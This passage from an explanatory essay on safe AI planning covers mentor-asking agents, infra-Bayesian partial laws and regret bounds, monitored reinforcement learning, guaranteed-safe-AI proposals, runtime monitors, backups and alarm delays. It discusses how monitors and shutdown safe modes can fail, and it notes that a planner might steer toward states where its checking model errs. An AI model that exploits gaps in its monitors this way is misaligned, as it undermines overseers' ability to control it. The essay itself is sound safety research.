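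Disaster copies would not correct this mistake. They can stop the agent from doing something recognisably new, but betting on a coin is not new. A chosen plan can still have a positive optimism gap outside the events the copies cover.

The theorem also allows the mentor to trigger E. The agent is most likely to hand over control in a new situation, where the mentor has no experience either. An operator asked to run the pump's 1,001st cycle may simply run it. Cohen and Hutter assume that people trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe, but they also note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. The agent may ask for help in a dangerous situation that a person might never have reached alone and may not know how to handle.

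Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, raise another objection to reward guarantees of this kind. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent's plan with the mentor's from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already caused a disaster and the mentor could do no better from there, the agent counts as having matched the mentor. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards the agent and the mentor earn from the same starting state. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to 0, even if there are infinitely many states and some errors are irreversible.

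Plaut and colleagues don't need a Bayesian class of models that contains the true world, but no result of this kind is possible without some assumption. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent without help or prior knowledge can't tell which is which. They assume that what the agent has learned from the mentor in one state also applies in similar states, though less reliably the more the states differ. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, which sometimes asks for help. It also asks when its current state is far from every state where it has already had help.

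Their guarantee improves slowly when states have many features. In n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps. The assumption about similar states can also fail for the same reason that a model set leaves out the true world. If the agent measures the pump's temperature and pressure but not its seal, the states before cycles 1,000 and 1,001 look almost identical, so the agent has no extra reason to ask when the seal is worn.

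## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Plaut and colleagues assume only that what is right in one state is roughly right in similar ones, which is far less than a full model of the world. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, every hypothesis makes limited claims of this sort. Each is a *partial law*, which fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The true world only has to satisfy one of these laws, so no hypothesis has to describe it completely.

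In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa Kosoy offered the theory as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem and, more generally, to the problem of hypothesis sets that leave out the true world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy justified the need for a solution with the familiar argument that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is too big to fit among them.

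### From worlds to laws

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives a simple example that involves no planning. In a sequence of zeros and ones, every second digit repeats the one before it. The other digits can follow any rule, including one that no computer could calculate. The hypothesis "every second digit is a repeat" is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which the repeats always occur.

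Kosoy proves that for any countable list of such hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every hypothesis on the list that the true process satisfies. In the example, the forecaster becomes ever more certain of the repeats, even if the other digits depend on its forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter's predictor could fail in a similar world, where each observation repeated the agent's action, because its models had to predict the actions too. However, Kosoy's theorem does not account for the computation needed to make the forecasts, and it gives no limit on how long the convergence takes.

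For a planner, a law must also cover the effects of the planner's actions, so a law L gives each plan π a credal set L(π) of probability distributions over complete histories. The true world μ *satisfies* L if, for every plan, the distribution that μ produces is in that plan's credal set. The value of a plan under the law, V(π, L), is its lowest expected reward under any distribution in L(π).

An ordinary world model is a law whose credal sets each have one member. The sets used for step-by-step coverage are also laws, and the true world satisfies such a law if the true probabilities stay within the allowed sets after every history. Infra-Bayesianism adds an agent that has many laws and doesn't know which are true. The agent takes the worst case only over the possibilities a law allows, and it uses data to learn which laws it can rely on.

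The law "anything can happen" is true in every world, so any class that includes it contains a true law. But it guarantees nothing beyond what the agent's own choice already determines, so the class also needs a true law that gives a useful guarantee.

### What a patient agent can secure

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that they also lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(L) for the highest value that any plan has under L. The *regret* of a plan π against the law is

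R(π, L) = V*(L) − V(π, L).

Regret compares the agent with someone who knew the law from the start but not the details it leaves open. A class of laws is *learnable* if we can choose one plan for each γ so that the regret against every law in the class tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, so a thousand steps of trying things out add very little to its regret.

If the true world satisfies L, then

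V(π, μ) ≥ V(π, L) = V*(L) − R(π, L).

The inequality holds for the same reason as the original guarantee, because the minimum is taken over a set of distributions that includes the one μ produces. The regret vanishes as γ approaches 1, so in that limit the agent gets at least the worst-case value under the law. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that if the true world satisfies several laws, the agent does at least about as well as the highest of their worst-case guarantees.

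In the earlier example, an agent with two wrong models of a fair coin gave up a safe option worth 0.6 to make bets worth 0.55. Let L be the law that the safe option pays 0.6, which leaves the bets completely open. The fair coin satisfies L, and V*(L) is at least 0.6, so an agent with vanishing regret against L will average at least 0.6 in the long run, even if none of its hypotheses describes the coin.

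Such an agent is easy to build when it faces the same few actions at every step and nothing carries over between steps. It usually chooses the action with the highest average reward so far, and it tries the others less and less often but never stops trying them. Suppose a true law guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6 from one action. Once the agent has tried that action often enough, the action's observed average will be about 0.6 or more. If the average for the action it currently prefers falls below this, the agent switches, so its overall average can't stay below 0.6. The same rule works for every law that limits the outcomes of each action separately, and the agent doesn't need a list of these laws.

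Classes of laws with finitely many states are also learnable if, under each law, the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever happens in the parts that the law leaves open.

### Omega's two questions

A thought experiment shows how a credal set can help against an opponent who predicts the agent. The opponent, Omega, has two unrelated yes-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks the agent one of them, and the agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows both answers and how the agent would bet on each question.

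Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bets affect neither. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob must consider at least one of the two bets at least 50% likely to win, so he always bets, expecting to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. On average he loses 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10, or about 48 cents a round. If he notices that "yes" keeps losing and switches to "no", Omega predicts that too. To avoid these losses, he would have to consider models in which Omega's choice depends on his bets.

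Ingrid's hypothesis fixes the probabilities of the answers but not how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains every joint distribution with those probabilities. For any betting plan, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks a question she gets wrong whenever there is one. Every plan that includes a bet has a negative guaranteed value, so she declines to bet and loses nothing.

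Ingrid could do better by choosing between yes and no with a coin that Omega can't predict. She would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, for a guaranteed gain of five cents. The theory usually excludes this by treating the result of any randomising device as one more observation that the world may influence. This precaution is sensible against Omega, but it makes the agent give up safe gains against weaker opponents.

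### What if the laws leave something out?

A reader of the original posts objected that an agent whose hypotheses leave out some possibilities doesn't know the worst case any more than it knows the average. The reader also doubted that anyone should plan for the worst, because people might have a stroke in the next few seconds but don't choose what to do on that basis.

Defenders answer the second point by saying that the agent assumes the worst only about what it has no way of learning, so it doesn't plan for every conceivable disaster. For example, one of its laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law can plan accordingly.

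In another discussion, someone asked how an agent could justify assigning probabilities to laws when the truth is outside its hypothesis class. Kosoy answered that the class probably contains a non-trivial law that coarsens the truth, which means it omits some details but is right about the rest. One could build such a class by imagining a list of worlds far too large to compute with, weighted by simplicity, and replacing each world with a manageable law that the world satisfies.

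This answers the objection if the law is true, because the worst case under a true law is at least as bad as reality, even if there are many worlds nobody has thought of. But "probably" is a judgement about the world that no theorem supports, and a non-trivial law can still be useless. For the pump with the hidden seal, "a cycle takes less than a minute" may be true and non-trivial, but it doesn't limit the risk of failure. "The risk of failure is at most 0.5 per cycle" is relevant and true, but it is a very weak guarantee. "The risk is at most 0.001" would be useful, but it is false once the seal has failed.

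The guarantee is also less informative than the original one. A worst-case planner with the true world in its set can compute a lower bound on how well its plan will do before carrying it out. An infra-Bayesian agent is only guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as the best true law in its class allows, and nobody can tell how well that is without knowing which laws are true.

### Room for waste

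An agent can have low regret against every model in a class and still behave very foolishly outside it. Suppose that action X has no loss and action Y has a loss of 1, and that after each action the agent sees a 0 or a 1, which does not affect the loss. The class contains only worlds where each action gives a 1 with some fixed probability. The agent chooses Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks. In every world in the class, the pattern soon breaks, and the expected total loss is at most about 2.2. If the observations alternate forever, the agent loses 1 at every step.

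Partial laws solve this version of the problem. Under the law "anything can happen", always choosing X still loses nothing, while the foolish plan loses 1 at every step of the alternating sequence. The foolish plan therefore has large regret against this law, so an agent that has learned to do well against the law can't follow that plan.

But the problem returns if the observations affect the agent's loss. Suppose each 1 adds 10 to it. Under "anything can happen", the worst case is then an endless run of ones, which gives a loss of 10 per step even with the best plan. The alternating sequence gives an average loss of 5 per step, or 6 with the foolish plan, so the foolish plan still does much better than that worst case. Laws that only limit the probability of a 1 don't help either. Unless they allow endless ones, the alternating pattern soon breaks under them, as it does in the original class.

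In general, the agent can lose up to the difference between the best it could do in the true world and what its best true law guarantees. Here that difference is 5 per step, so the agent can keep the bad habit, which loses only 1.

A law can prevent the waste without describing the whole sequence. Suppose the observation is 0 at every position divisible by a square larger than 1 (such as 4, 8, 9 and 12) and 1 everywhere else. About 60.8% of the observations are then ones, which produce a loss of 6.08 per step. The law "positions divisible by 4 or 9 have a 0" leaves two thirds of the positions unspecified, so it guarantees a loss of at most 6.67 per step. Also choosing Y throughout this sequence would raise the loss to 7.08, which exceeds this bound. An agent with low regret against the law therefore can't keep choosing Y, even though the law leaves many of the zeros unexplained.

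The critic who worked out these examples also gave an everyday version. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It has no law about the rest of its day, so it assumes the worst there. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If this unrelated luck outweighs the harm of the burn, the agent can touch the stove and still do better than the minimum its law guarantees, so the guarantee no longer ensures that it acts on what it knows about the stove.

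Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but she expected natural algorithms that satisfy the bound to behave better. Such an algorithm would now and then pick a law that is still plausible and follow the plan that is best under that law, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. She looked for a stronger condition that would forbid touching the stove, but rejected her first attempt. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class may have to touch the stove occasionally, since touching it could always have some benefit.

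The critic also considered adding laws that limit the average loss from everything except the stove. A single long stretch of bad luck refutes a law that applies to every hundred steps, and the agent may have to spend much of its life testing a law that applies to its whole life.

For safety, one can reduce but not eliminate the problem by giving reward only for avoiding harm, so that good weather can't make up for a burn. If the best true law allows one injury per thousand trips, the guarantee still permits the robot to cause injuries at that rate, even if a careful robot would cause only one per million.

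### How long the learning takes

Appel and Kosoy's paper bounds regret over a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round, the agent chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For each action, a law gives a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and the environment may choose any of them, taking the whole history into account. Regret is T times the law's best guaranteed reward per round, minus the agent's expected total reward. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects around it fairly well. But people may react to how the robot has treated them, so the law gives only a set of probabilities for their behaviour.

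The algorithm gets its forecasts from an imaginary betting market. Each law has a bettor who, if the law is true, profits whenever the forecasts contradict it. The algorithm chooses the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept winning would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't keep contradicting a true law.

Forecasts can be consistent with a true law and still be too optimistic. Suppose the law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action, and the actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is too high but doesn't contradict the law. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts exceed the rewards. By their formula, there is a 99% probability that the forecasts over a million rounds overestimate the rewards by at most about 4,700 in total, or 0.005 per round.

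The argument for the pessimistic bettor doesn't depend on any law being true, so it limits even errors that all the laws share. But it limits only the average error over rounds that the agent has actually played. A single forecast of a reward of 1 before a disaster adds just a millionth to the average error over a million rounds.

For several kinds of problem, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to 0. For T repeated episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, the bound is √(H²S³AT), apart from constants and logarithms. If the best guaranteed total per episode is at most 1, and there are ten steps, ten states and four actions, this formula gives an average shortfall of 0.1 per episode after about 40 million episodes. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

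*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each law is a set of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible so far. It chooses the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the observed average falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements is at most proportional to the logarithm of T. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the law allows but the environment doesn't produce.

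This method has a regret of about T^(2/3). A second version replaces the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a gradual penalty and stops repeating an action once the results are surprising enough. This lowers the regret to about √T, which is essentially the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement. But they prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. In another example, learning remains hard even though finding the best action is easy once the law is known.

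The ellipsoid starts out too small, so the worst outcome inside it is often milder than the worst outcome the law allows. The learner therefore overrates actions it knows little about. Kosoy and Pathak intend this, because optimism makes the learner try these actions, and the results then correct its estimates. This works well if the learner can tolerate a bad result.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

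Some classes of laws are unlearnable because a bad choice can have permanent effects. Suppose that under one law, choosing X at the first step gives a reward of 1 forever and choosing Y gives 0 forever. Under a second law, the effects are reversed. A plan that chooses X with probability q has a regret of 1 − q against the first law and q against the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, however patient the agent is, so no class that contains both laws is learnable. Allowing laws that leave part of the world unspecified doesn't help, because each of these two fully specified worlds is also a law.

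The learnability results exclude such pairs by assumption. In the result for finitely many states, the agent can always return to where it was. In Appel and Kosoy's episodes, everything starts afresh after H steps, so one mistake can ruin only one episode. Irreversible mistakes remain an open problem in Kosoy's theory, as in most learning theory. The simple rule for repeated choices requires the agent to keep trying every action, including one that would destroy it.

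Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a mild version of this danger in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They describe the agent as the first implementation of its kind, for problems without states. Its beliefs are a finite set of probability distributions, each with a weight and an added constant, and it chooses the plan whose lowest value across the set is highest. Bayes' rule discards the value of outcomes that could have happened but didn't, and a worst-case planner that did the same might abandon a plan that was best when it began. When this agent updates, it adds that value to the constants, so it still judges the plan as a whole by its minimum.

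In the test, one arm of a slot machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, but not "safe" ones, the better arm could also lose 1,000. The paper's regret figures imply that this loss occurred on about 1% of pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case among the safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to them.

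| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior. It did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but only when that prior was very confident. When the risk is a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a Bayesian who knows which arm gives rewards more often will avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above about 4%.

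Caution lowers reward in the mostly safe worlds, where each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average. A regret of 39.6 therefore corresponds to 99 such pulls, apparently almost every pull in a run. The agents' hypotheses included both kinds of world throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of giving hypotheses the wrong weights, not of leaving out the true world.

In another test, the first arm gave a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed a reward probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would do the same. Their agent also stays with the second arm when the first does better every time. They defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be setting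 a trap. But this agent has only one law, and the simple rule of choosing the arm with the better average so far would also secure 0.4 in the long run, and would get 0.7 if the first arm kept giving rewards at that rate.

### Laws that are true only so far

The pump can satisfy a law for 1,000 cycles and then violate it. Suppose one law caps the failure risk at 0.001 for every cycle, and a weaker law sets the same cap for only the first 1,000 cycles. The real pump satisfies only the weaker law. Data from the first 1,000 cycles can't distinguish the two laws, just as they can't distinguish a model from its disaster copy.

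A class with both laws covers the truth, but the weaker law gives no guarantee about running cycle 1,001. If a failure does permanent damage and the agent earns more by running the pump than by stopping, no plan can have low regret against both laws, because the agent should keep the pump running under the stronger law and stop it under the weaker one. A learner that favours the law with the better guarantee will run the next cycle. Cohen and Hutter's agent, with enough disaster copies in its set, would stop or ask its mentor, but it would do the same before many harmless events. Learning is possible again if the class contains only the stronger law, but that class no longer covers the truth.

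Some laws are more likely than others to stay true under new plans, depending on what makes them true. Kosoy gives the example of a noisy sensor with three possible readings, which shows one of the three at random 30% of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever is in front of the sensor. This bound depends only on how the sensor works, so it will hold even in situations nobody has seen. A law about how often pedestrians step aside for a robot depends on their habits, which the robot's next plan may change. A law that leaves the pedestrians' behaviour open stays true, but the worst case then includes pedestrians who block the robot's way all day.

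Even the law about the sensor fails if the planner's actions damage the sensor. Someone could write a weaker law that doesn't constrain the readings after any damage, but they would have to know how the sensor could break and whether the next plan might break it.

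## Keeping the planner where the models have been checked

A model that is wrong about some situation does no harm if the planner never gets into that situation. Running the planner only under conditions where the models have been tested may therefore be an easier way to get coverage than enlarging the model set. A monitor compares events with the models' predictions, and a simple backup takes over if the two disagree or if the system is about to leave the tested conditions.

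The proof for step-by-step coverage supports this idea. It uses the true probabilities only at states the plan can reach, so the allowed sets need to contain the true probabilities only inside the tested region. For runs that leave the region, the calculation needs a lower bound on the backup's value from the state where it takes over. Suppose a plan stays inside the region with probability at least 0.9 and does no harm there, and the backup avoids harm at least 95% of the time. The probability of a harmless run is then at least 0.995. Without a bound for the backup, the guarantee is only 0.9.

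### Justified Speculative Control

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) combine such a monitor with a controller that learns by trial and error. They call the method Justified Speculative Control. In their example, a car follows another and must not hit it.

Engineers write a model that lists the actions the controller may take in each state and gives the equations of motion. They then use a theorem prover to prove that cars obeying both never collide, however long they drive. In this model, the following car may always brake, but it may close the gap faster only if, one control cycle later, it would still have room to stop closing before the cars touch.

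Software derives two tests from the model. The *controller monitor* checks whether the model allows a proposed action in the current state. The *model monitor* checks whether the equations of motion could have produced the last change of state. Each control cycle then runs as follows:

1. The model monitor checks the last change of state.
2. If the change fits the model, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor allows.
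3. If the change doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action at all.
4. The car carries out the action, and the learner updates on the result.

When the monitor raises an alarm, this method removes the restrictions on actions and has no safe mode to switch to. Once the model has failed, the proof no longer shows that the listed actions are safe, and avoiding a crash may require an unlisted one.

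Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner reaches only safe states, even during training, if the model correctly describes the result of every allowed action in every state. This assumption is a form of step-by-step coverage, and under it the model monitor never raises an alarm. When the assumption is in doubt, we can conclude only that the current state is safe if every change so far has fitted the model. The next change might not fit, and the monitor checks it only after it happens.

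Fulton and Platzer compared their method with ordinary learning in simulations from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. After 1,000 training steps, the ordinary learner crashed from 10,644 of these states and the monitored learner from none. But the monitored car fell so far behind that it lost the leader from 12,559 states. It followed steadily from only 289, compared with 42 for the ordinary learner.

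They then broke the model's assumptions by shifting the cars' relative position by 2 units with a probability of 5%. The monitored learner crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, while the ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,500. In a variant, the learner responds to an alarm by trying to return to states that fit the model. This reduced the crashes from 3 to 2 when the probability of a shift was 5%, and from 41 to 34 when it was 50%. These are good results, but the test was mild because the model was right again between shifts, so the car could get back to conditions where the proof applied. On an icy road, the model would stay wrong and the car couldn't recover in this way.

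### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed in the online discussion of it that the monitor switch the AI system to a safe mode, in which people can disable it. He would also rely on a learned model for safety proofs only in situations within the range of its training data.

Skalse illustrates this with chess. A network learns the rules, and its developers estimate how often it predicts a move's result wrongly. A verifier then proves that, assuming the network's predictions are right, a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Skalse concedes that the program might steer towards positions where the network is wrong. But the developers can compare each prediction with the actual board during play, and shut the program down at the first mismatch.

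Chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction refutes the model. The board shows the complete state of the game, and stopping early forfeits at most one game.

Nora Ammann describes a more general design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In a *black-box simplex* architecture, an advanced controller runs the system and a more conservative one stands by. A check only has to establish, a couple of steps ahead, that the conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller's whole plan is safe. If the advanced controller is about to take the system out of the states where recovery is possible, the conservative one takes over.

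### A reserve for recovery

The forecast that a plan will stay in the tested region comes from the models themselves. For example, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts a car's state several steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted state is unsafe. The car then slows down and keeps to its lane. If the predictions are too optimistic, the monitor accepts dangerous commands. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans may then find one that the models wrongly predict will stay inside the region.

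An *invariant* makes the planner much less dependent on long forecasts. It is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted action. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a paper that Platzer co-wrote, explain this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. If the train is at position x, has speed v and can brake at a rate B, the invariant is

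x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The second term is the stopping distance, which is 1,000 metres at 40 metres per second with a braking rate of 0.8 m/s². Suppose the train can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and the controller acts once a second. One second of acceleration moves the train 40.25 metres and raises its speed to 40.5 metres per second, from which it needs 1,025.2 metres to stop. The controller therefore permits acceleration only if at least 1,065.4 metres of track remain. It always permits full braking, because the stopping distance then shrinks by exactly the distance travelled.

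The proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start, every permitted action preserves it, and while it holds the train can't be past e, because a stopping distance is never negative. The controller doesn't have to forecast the whole journey. An error of one metre per second in the predicted position can grow to 600 metres over a ten-minute forecast, but the controller measures the position again every second, so a little extra track is enough to cover the error.

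The same method can keep a planner in a tested region. The controller permits an action only if the backup could still bring the system to rest inside the region from every next state the models allow. The models then need to cover only one step and the backup's run, not the whole plan.

The guarantee now depends heavily on the backup. If wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.6 m/s², a train that has just accelerated at the limit needs 1,366.9 metres to stop and overshoots by 342 metres. The train may have passed every earlier check without braking once, in which case the data contained no sign that the brakes were weak.

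Feng and colleagues reduce this dependence by letting the controller learn how well the brakes work. In one version, the actual acceleration is θ times the commanded acceleration plus φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller begins with cautious bounds on both and tightens them as it measures. Suppose the strongest braking command is 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1, the train brakes at 0.6 m/s² or more and needs at most 1,333 metres to stop from 40 m/s. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, 941 metres are enough, which gives the planner more freedom.

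Measurements contain noise, so each bound has a small probability of being wrong. Feng and colleagues subtract these probabilities from a fixed failure budget, such as one in a million. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², a bound from one measurement needs a margin of 0.48 m/s² to stay within that budget, and a bound from the average of 100 measurements needs 0.048 m/s². Spreading the budget over 1,000 updates raises the margin for the 100-measurement average only to 0.060 m/s². The learner may choose which measurements to combine, but it must do so before seeing their values, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones.

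In another version, the slope of the track is unknown and varies, but how fast it can change has a known limit. A measurement at one place then gives a bound that loosens with distance. Far from any measurement, the controller assumes the worst slope the designers allowed for. The train may still enter unfamiliar track, but it must leave more room for braking. The budget covers only unlucky measurements, though. If the brakes fade on a long descent, θ is not a constant, and the bounds can be false even when every measurement is accurate.

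Several other methods restrict a planner to conditions that its data support. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes filters that act near states the data don't support, and FORTRESS, a system that links reasoning about unfamiliar situations to fallback planning. According to the survey, most studies test a single detector, controller switch or release, rather than a system whose models are repeatedly updated. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports that developers of AI systems built on large general-purpose models typically have neither certified operating regions nor verified fallbacks.

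### Detection takes time

When models predict only probabilities, one surprising observation proves little. A monitor can instead track the ratio of the probability a rival description of the world gave the observations to the probability each model gave them. Suppose it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1,000 for every model in the set. If one of the models is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to one in 1,000.

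The natural logarithm of these odds gives the evidence in nats, so odds of 1,000 to 1 are about 6.9 nats. If the rival is true, each step adds, on average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the rival's prediction and the model's. If that divergence is 0.05 nats per step for the best model, the alarm comes after about 138 steps.

For a sensor with normally distributed noise, a constant prediction error of d standard deviations gives d²/2 nats per reading. The table shows how long the alarm takes to go off for different errors, and the probability of harm before it does if every step carries a 0.1% risk.

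| Prediction error (standard deviations of the noise) | Nats per step | Steps until the alarm | Probability of harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,382 | 75% |
| 0.32 | 0.05 | 138 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.2% |

With one reading per second, a train at 40 metres per second covers 5.5 kilometres in 138 steps, more than five times its stopping distance. A reserve that lasts one control cycle is therefore enough for an obvious fault but not for a subtle one, which is safe only if the backup still works after the system has followed a wrong model for 138 steps.

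A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. At odds of 20 to 1, the alarm comes after about 60 steps, and the limit on the probability of a false alarm rises to one in 20. These figures also assume that the monitor already has the right rival. If it starts with 1,000 equally weighted rivals, the odds for the right one have to grow by another factor of 1,000, which doubles the 138 steps to 276.

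*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers set a deadline for responding to each violated assumption, because an alarm is useless if it comes too late for anyone to intervene safely. It also recommends watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as more frequent replanning or a safety filter that activates more often. Such signs don't always appear. In the adaptive-control case, the measured output kept improving until shortly before the system became unstable.

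### Failures without warning

The calculation assumes that every step provides some evidence. There may be none before a sudden failure, as with the pump whose seal wore out during 1,000 safe cycles.

Confinement could still have protected the pump. If engineers had run similar pumps for 1,000 cycles and replaced the seal in this one after 900, the planner would never have left the tested range. But they would have had to decide that the number of cycles mattered. They can't keep every condition within its tested range, because the date and the age of every part take new values each day, and the planner could never act. So people have to judge which conditions can safely go beyond the tested range, and that judgement is itself a model of the world that may leave something out.

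Better-calibrated probabilities don't solve this problem. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues this for missing variables and wrong model structure, and proposes that models expose the assumptions they depend on so that a monitor can check them. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for a certain range of visibility, and that has to keep checking it is still within that range. This works for fog, because engineers know that fog matters, but not for an overlooked seal.

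A reserve for recovery can protect against some sudden failures that nobody foresaw, provided they don't also affect the backup. If the train's motor suddenly fails, whatever the cause, the train can still stop in time as long as the brakes work.

### When the safe mode is covered

A safe mode is also a plan, and it takes over when the models turn out to be wrong, so it needs its own one-sided coverage, starting from the state where the switch happens. This is easiest when the safe mode relies on few assumptions. For example, "full braking slows the train by at least 0.6 m/s²" can stay true even if every model of the timetable and the passengers is wrong.

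According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), how much safety a backup adds depends on how much the monitor covers, how fast the switch is, what the backup can handle and how independent it is. Independence is easy to overestimate. Suppose the models fail in one run out of 100, and the backup would fail in one run out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in one run out of 100,000. But if a tenth of the model failures come from a broken sensor that the backup also needs, both occur in about one run out of 1,000. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure in sensing, models or timing can undermine both the permission to act and the fallback.

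Stopping isn't always safe either. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that has to interrupt its work while carrying a mug can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Someone can switch off a chess program at any moment, but a power grid needs a controller to balance supply and demand, so the backup controller needs a good enough model of the grid. If an AI system has already sent instructions to people or other computers, switching it off doesn't withdraw those instructions.

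### Can partial assumptions support a guarantee?

Software engineers usually object that nobody can model the world well enough. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers get only estimates for the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so the proof did not address the other 80%. Dickson also points out that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash, despite heavy investment and the lives at stake.

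Biology and society are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. It isn't even clear whose mind one would have to model to predict whether a chatbot's answer might mislead someone.

Skalse replies that a useful proof doesn't need a complete model. It can use partial laws, which are assumptions about only part of the world. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure, given some assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Typically the proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Engineers can likewise show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate,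 or that an aircraft's controller keeps it stable for a given range of weights and speeds without predicting the weather on each flight.

Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation. For example, a model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For viruses, she suggests checking each protein that a DNA sequence encodes against the proteins on the surface of human cells. If none of the encoded proteins could help a virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

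This is far easier than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had also mentioned using the gene-editing method CRISPR to insert DNA directly into human cells, which requires no such protein. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes avoiding the biological question by having the synthesis machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then has to cover only the machine and its list, but the machine can't make anything new until the board has approved it.

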